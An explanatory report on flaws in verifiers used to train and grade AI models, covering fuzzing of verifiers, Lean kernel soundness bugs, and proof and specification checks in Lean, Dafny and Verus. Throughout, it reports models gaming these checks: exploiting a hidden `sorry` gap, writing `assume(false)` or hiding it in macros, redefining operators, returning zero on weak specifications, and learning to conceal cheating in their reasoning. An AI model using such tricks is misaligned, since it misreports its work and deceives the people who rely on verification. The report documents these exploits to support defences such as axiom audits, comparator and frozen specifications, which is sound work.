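Developers can also look for flaws in a verifier before a model exploits them. One way is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see which ones it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (June 2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests, such as one to schedule a meeting).

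Ray generated wrong outputs and gave each one to both a faulty verifier and a stricter version. An output that passes the first and fails the second points to a specific bug. Ray then added the stricter checks one at a time. For tool calls, the results were:

| Checks so far | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 87.4% |
| The tool's name is right | 74.8% |
| The values are right | 37.4% |
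| There are no extra fields | 24.8% |
| No field appears twice | 12.4% |
| The output contains nothing else | 0% |

Each check removed the errors it was written to catch but let the others through. Even a simple learning program, which chose from a fixed set of outputs and adjusted its choices according to the reward, could find such errors. With the faulty tool-call verifier, its average reward reached 1.00, but only 17.8% of its outputs were correct according to the strict version. With the strict verifier, the average reward and the share of correct outputs were both about 92%.

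The final 0% covers only the kinds of error that Ray thought to generate. Ray also planted the bugs in the faulty verifiers, so the percentages don't show how common such bugs are in practice. Existing software did better. The widely available checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics outputs, and all ten contained the correct number but didn't present it as a final answer. Some developers would accept those. A verifier that is too strict can withhold the reward from correct work. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong outputs but could read only 76 of the 100 outputs in the full test, compared with 90 for math-verify.

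Ray didn't train any language models, so the study can't show which bugs would do the most damage in real training. Arunkumar and colleagues, whose model learned to pad its explanations of security decisions, provide some evidence. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that led to padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time. A verifier that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

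Other faulty verifiers did little harm. One kind used an outdated copy of the security policy with a rule missing. Leaving out the most important rule changed 10% of decisions, but the verifier still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Models trained with outdated policies had final scores of 0.875 and 0.840, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for models trained with the exact verifier. In a single run, a language-model judge that had ranked explanations well in the audit also worked about as well as the exact verifier.

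Errors that gave explanations too much credit did more damage than errors that gave too little, probably because a model can learn to produce whatever earns the undeserved credit. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the work with different software, although the size of the effect changed. Their audit required an exact verifier for comparison, which developers rarely have outside artificial tasks.

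### What happens after a loophole is closed

Researchers who train models with formal verifiers now often block particular tricks in advance. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for programs, gives no reward for a condition that is always true, or for an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) had to remove tasks with weak specifications after models learned to pass some of them by returning zero.

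Blocking one trick doesn't always lead the model to find another. In the train puzzles, the renaming checker prevented the shortcut for the whole run, and *Gaia2* reports no further hacking after the style check was added. As with other faulty verifiers, a remaining gap does harm mainly when exploiting it earns more reward than honest work, which is more likely on hard tasks. GPT-5-nano listed the trains in 184 of the hardest 250 puzzles but in none of the easiest 250, of which it solved 99%.

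Developers can't tell from a rising reward which of these outcomes they have, since Moya and colleagues proved that the training records alone can't reveal wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The renaming test could reveal them because it used a fact that the ordinary checker didn't use, namely that a train's name has nothing to do with where it is going. For the trip to Paris, the equivalent would be to ask the user whether they need a hotel room on the first night.

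## Proof assistants and verified programs as the strictest test

Proof assistants make the strongest case for attaching a formal system to a language model. The program that graded the train puzzles checked only the final answer, but Lean's kernel checks every step from the axioms to the theorem, so a model can't pass with reasoning that only sounds right.

Consider a well-known false proof that 2 = 1. Suppose $a = b$ and neither is zero:

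1. $a^2 = ab$
2. $a^2 - b^2 = ab - b^2$
3. $(a-b)(a+b) = b(a-b)$
4. $a + b = b$
5. $2b = b$, so $2 = 1$

Line 4 divides both sides of line 3 by $a - b$, which is zero. A hurried reader might miss this because each line looks like ordinary algebra. In Lean, the theorem that allows this kind of cancellation requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so the argument fails at line 4.

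Formal proofs used to take too long for most purposes. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics, about 45% of them with Lean code. Its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI published Lean proofs of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The second result was formalized in Lean the day after the models found it, as OpenAI describes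 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The main result has a Lean proof, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. This is weak evidence that Lean catches sign errors. If errors were equally common in papers with and without Lean code, three separate errors would all fall in the 55% without it about 17% of the time. If the three papers share one mistake, the chance is closer to 55%.

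A Lean check can still mislead people. The software around the kernel can report an unfinished proof as complete, the kernel can have a bug, and the theorem can differ from the one people wanted to prove.

### Unfinished proofs that passed

Lean accepts this line with only a warning:

`theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry`

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder that lets people leave a gap in a proof and fill it later. It uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything". Automated proof graders therefore usually reject any proof in which Lean reports a `sorry`.

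In Lean 4.9.0, this safeguard could fail. Under certain conditions, the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal, left a gap in the proof without reporting a `sorry`, so the proof compiled and passed the usual scan. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its small theorem-proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, sometimes exploited this fault.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the effect in August on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. They compared two ways of using the model. In plain sampling, it wrote complete proofs independently. In tree search, it also broke the problem into smaller goals, and the software concentrated on goals that led to proofs that compiled. The table shows how many of the 659 problems each method seemed to solve:

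| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search, although it might steer the model towards the fault because an unfinished proof that compiles earns the same reward as a real one. The last column gives some support for their view. With 128 attempts, the audit removed nearly the same share of proofs from both methods. The search found more real proofs as well as more false ones.

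The audit used the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier results. Vamshi and Yang added it to every proof that compiled and removed the proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. If a proof also contained one of the suspicious patterns DeepSeek had described, they deleted the pattern and confirmed that the proof stopped compiling.

Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from the two other models they tested, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. So a flaw in the checker isn't enough unless the model also tends to write proofs that exploit it. DeepSeek trained its model by reinforcement learning on whether Lean accepted its proofs, which may have reinforced the exploit, but they tested only the finished model.

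The same command exposes a different fault, which the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could use both results to show that an empty string isn't empty, and from that contradiction derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

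Lean's editor marked this "proof" as checked, but it relied on the kernel trusting a calculation by compiled code, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Anyone who printed the axioms would have seen it. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days of the report.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel bug of July 2026 was more serious, because listing the axioms doesn't reveal a fault in the kernel. It was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

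On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new kinds of mathematical object from existing ones. In one unusual arrangement, the kernel dropped part of such a definition before checking it, so someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction.

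Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later.

Nanoda had a separate bug. It inspected the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to check a name in one kind of expression, and Kumar's proof put such an expression there. Nanoda's bug was already public, and a fix had come out a week before the report about Lean, but the Collatz proof had passed a slightly older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The episode shows that an invalid proof can pass two kernels at once, but not that models look for kernel bugs on their own.

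If two proof-checking kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in a million. That is good protection against accidental errors, but the calculation doesn't apply to a proof built to exploit a known bug in each kernel.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the problem lies in Lean's design, because its kernel does too much. Isabelle and a related system, HOL Light, start from a few axioms and construct things like recursive data structures from them. That takes a great deal of work, but the constructions stay outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

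Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and had found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, so a second kernel does protect against many bugs, at least if users keep it up to date. But this doesn't answer Paulson's argument about size, since a smaller kernel would have had fewer places for those mistakes. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

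### Kernels that check each other

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and one command would recheck a whole project with all of them. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes what each adds:

- Nanoda is an independent program, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the official kernel.
- Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, and its developers are still working on a proof that it is correct. It shared the Collatz bug because they had copied that part of the design.
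- Con-leche has a completed proof that it is consistent.
- Con-ron is a version of con-leche in the Rust language, with a proof that it follows the same checking method.

Claude wrote con-leche and the proof that it is consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a member of the Lean team. "Consistent" means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts is true in some situation described in set theory. Con-leche therefore can't accept two theorems that contradict each other. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem would lead us to expect that it needs an outside assumption of this kind.

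The proof covers con-leche's checking method, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program or in the software that runs alongside it. The purpose of con-ron is to guard against those bugs. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler as well, so a false proof would probably fail in one of the two checkers.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. Another undiscovered bug could have let a flawed proof through, but the flaw would have had to match that bug, which seems unlikely unless somebody arranged it.

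Hales worries about that kind of arrangement. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), he asks how anyone could prove that an AI that searched the kernel for faults didn't leave a hidden defect or back door while searching or repairing it. Having several kernels written by different people reduces this risk, but less so if the same few AI models help write and repair all of them.

Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He is more reassuring about Lean's logic than about its code. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows that mathematicians can translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and translate a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinities. There is therefore little more reason to doubt the logic than to doubt the foundations most mathematicians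 already accept. De Moura likewise describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in the theory.

Rechecking is becoming harder as projects grow. Con-leche can check Lean's main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But some projects now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of using external kernels won't scale to them.

### The right proof of the wrong theorem

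Buzzard gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

This mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel works. A mistake that leaves a true but easier statement is more dangerous. Suppose the writer remembers to require positive numbers but types $a$ instead of $b$, so that the statement becomes

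$$a^n + a^n \ne c^n$$

This is true because, if the two sides were equal, $c/a$ would be a fraction whose $n$th power is 2, and no such fraction exists. A good student could prove this, and Lean would correctly accept the proof as a theorem named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

The Lean code and the paper can also be about different results. Buzzard writes that 290 of the OpenAI theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who has heard that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem, which would be wrong in about 13% of cases.

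For a statement as short as Fermat's, any mathematician who knows Lean can make the comparison. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the main library. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

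He adds that the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that its software proved it. If a definition were wrong, the classification would probably leave out a group or include one that doesn't exist, making the statement false. This reasoning works well for a theorem that leaves little room for error, but it would not catch the misprinted version of Fermat's theorem, which is easier to prove than the real one.

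A tool called comparator addresses another risk, that the submitted code changes what the theorem means. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the parts to fill in. Comparator builds the submission in isolation, replays the proof through the kernel, and checks that it proves the trusted statement. In an example from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the task is to define a number called `large` and prove that 37 < `large`. The solution sets `large` to 38, which is correct even if the person who wrote the statement intended a bigger number.

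The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for high-risk cases. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to deceive the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. That may be unfair to most of them, but it tells users to choose checks that would work against a deliberate attack. The main checks and their limits are:

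| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the proof | Invalid steps and openly unfinished proofs | Gaps in earlier results that the proof uses |
| Listing the axioms | Hidden gaps, invented axioms and reliance on compiled code | Kernel bugs |
| Comparator | Code that alters the theorem or interferes with the checking | Errors in the trusted statement, and some kernel bugs |
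| Independent kernels | Most bugs in a single kernel | Shared bugs, and proofs that use a different bug in each kernel |
| A person reading the statement | A theorem that isn't the intended one | Subtle errors in long definitions |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the Collatz bug could get past comparator, which then used only the official kernel. Comparator now also runs nanoda by default. Comparator would have stopped an attack through a kernel bug that the team had fixed a week earlier. Patrick Hulin had found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel.

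A small audit suggests that the most important of these checks in everyday use is comparing what a file proves with what people say it proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site's owners applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of their own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, and the owners had to correct them. One website isn't a representative sample, though its owners had no obvious reason to invent faults in their own work.

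### Proofs that nobody has read

Some critics think that even a perfect check would leave out what matters about a proof. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's release of 722 papers, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They fear there are too few people to find the valuable results among so many.

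In the post on Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but he regards this as "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself by studying the proofs.

Neither argument gives a reason to think the checked theorems are false, and we accept many results on authority without harm, including most of the mathematics behind bridges and phones. But the criticism identifies a gap between specification and purpose. "Produce a proof that Lean accepts" is a good specification for someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true, but 13 million lines that nobody can follow would satisfy it without helping someone who wants to understand why the theorem is true.

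### Verified programs

Developers can prove properties of software in much the same way. In Dafny, and in Verus, a similar system for the language Rust, the programmer writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code. Preconditions are what the code may assume about its input, and postconditions are what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the postconditions hold for every permitted input.

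Formally verifying a real project used to take years of expert effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proving a chosen security property is a more modest goal than proving that a library does everything right, but the property is often easy to state.

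As with a theorem, the proof covers only what is within its stated scope. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes feeding large numbers of awkward inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. This testing revealed an error that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports any running Lean program, not in the verified code.

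### When the specification is fixed

If a person has written the specification and the model isn't allowed to change it, the model can cheat by faking the proof or by altering the task. Faking the proof is easy in program verifiers because they include commands for accepting a statement without proof. Programmers need these commands to describe hardware or outside libraries that the verifier can't check.

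*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* gives an example from a language model. The function should return "true" exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote a loop that returns "false" if it meets a number that is too large. After the loop, it should have proved that all the numbers were below the threshold, but it wrote

`assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);`

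which tells Verus to take this for granted. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) classifies it as cheating. The loop happens to be correct, so the program works. But Verus would also have reported success if the loop had skipped the first number, which is the kind of mistake that the proof was supposed to rule out.

*TLA-Verus* (2026) lists more extreme forms. An agent can write `assume(false)`, from which every other statement follows. It can put that line in a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands, so that the proof contains only `m!();`. It can also mark a function as external, and Verus then accepts the function's specification without checking its body. In each case Verus reports no errors.

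Ordinary software can detect most of this. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* compares the program before and after the model's work, and rejects the new version if the model has added an assumption or changed a specification. In *TLA-Verus*, a submission may add proofs and supporting definitions but may not delete anything.

*Vero* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build verified software in Lean. Its grader restores everything outside the parts that the agent may edit, so a weakened specification reverts to the original. It then lists the axioms behind each theorem and accepts only Lean's three standard ones. This axiom check rejected 368 results, 232 of them from four projects that involve large but finite sets of cases. A natural way to prove a claim about such a set is to have compiled code test every case, but this adds an axiom that the grader doesn't accept.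 Many of the rejected claims may therefore be true, though Lean's kernel hasn't confirmed them.

Some tricks that the grader looks for use no forbidden axiom. An agent can override "less than or equal to" with an empty definition, which makes any requirement that uses the symbol easy to prove, whatever the program computes. The agent can also write two versions of a function. If the task is to sort a list, the official version can say only "the list that meets the specification", which makes the proof trivial. The agent then tells Lean to run a different version, with a real sorting method that nobody has verified.

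*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that when the verifier's verdict is also the training reward, a model can learn to obtain that verdict "by other means". Its training system therefore keeps the specification frozen and lets an audit overrule the verifier. The audit examines the submitted code rather than the model's reasoning, because earlier research found that penalising signs of cheating in the reasoning can teach a model to hide them.

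### When the model writes the specification

Software can check whether a specification has changed more easily than it can check whether a new one is adequate. Suppose a model has to specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, and it writes only that the result must be at least as large as every number in the list. A program could return 5 for the list 3, 1, 4 and still meet the specification. The specification should also require the result to be in the list.

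*Re:Form* trained small models to write Dafny specifications for Python programs. *Re:Form* (2025) examines 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning:

| What was wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specification was too weak or missed the intended meaning | 60 | 52.2% |
| Dafny couldn't verify the program against it | 51 | 44.3% |
| The specification was trivial | 4 | 3.5% |

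These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the model's specifications were weak overall. But they suggest that blatant cheating isn't the main problem. A filter that removed only trivial specifications would have caught 4 of the 64 that were too weak. The researchers found the others by comparing them with correct reference specifications, which developers wouldn't have for a new program.

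We can't tell from such a list whether the model was gaming the reward or didn't know what to require, but the result is the same for anyone who relies on the program.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) allows a direct comparison between faked proofs and faulty specifications. In vericoding, a model writes a program and proves that it meets a given specification. Many of the specifications were translated from other languages. The researchers inspected a small random sample of successes in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with five programs for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations, so nearly a quarter of the inspected programs solved a different problem from the intended one. The researchers found no cheating beyond the attempts that automatic checks had already caught, so the remaining errors were in the specifications.

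The models weren't at fault in those cases, because a trivial program that met a weak specification was a correct solution to the task as given. People also wrote some of the weak specifications, so human authorship doesn't guarantee a strong one.

Weak specifications do more damage in training data, where models can learn from them. *ExVerus* (2026) started from machine-made Verus tasks, many of which had conditions that are always true, such as "the result is zero or it isn't". It filtered them by asking a language model five times whether each task was trivial and taking the majority vote, which left 67 good tasks. This method takes little effort, but it again relies on a language model's judgment.

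Besides returning zero when a specification allowed it, Tan's models learned two other shortcuts. Some tasks included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the models called it. The reward also gave partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, and the models drifted towards standard templates that compile. Tan's remedy is to remove faulty tasks before training, but better tasks alone wouldn't correct the partial credit, which is a fault in the reward.

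A better approach is to test the specification itself. *SpecRL* does this with negative tests, which pair an input with a wrong output. If the program should return the largest number in a list, a negative test might pair the list 3, 1, 4 with the output 5. A specification that accepts this output is too weak, so the model gets a higher reward for specifications that reject more wrong outputs. The method can't detect a weakness that the tests don't cover.

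*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to real software, where developers describe bugs in ordinary language, often vaguely. An agent turns the description into a formal specification, then checks whether a program could satisfy that specification and still fail the tests for the bug. If so, the specification is too weak, and the agent revises it. The agent sees the correct fix and the tests while writing the specification, but the models that later attempt the task don't.

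Real programs also call functions that the fix doesn't change. Verifying all of them would take too long, so *SWE-Proof* summarises each one with an axiom about what it does. If a fix depends on a function that reads dates, for example, the axiom might state that the function always returns a valid date. The proof then holds only if the axiom is true, so anyone who wants to rely on the fix has to read the axioms as well as the specification.
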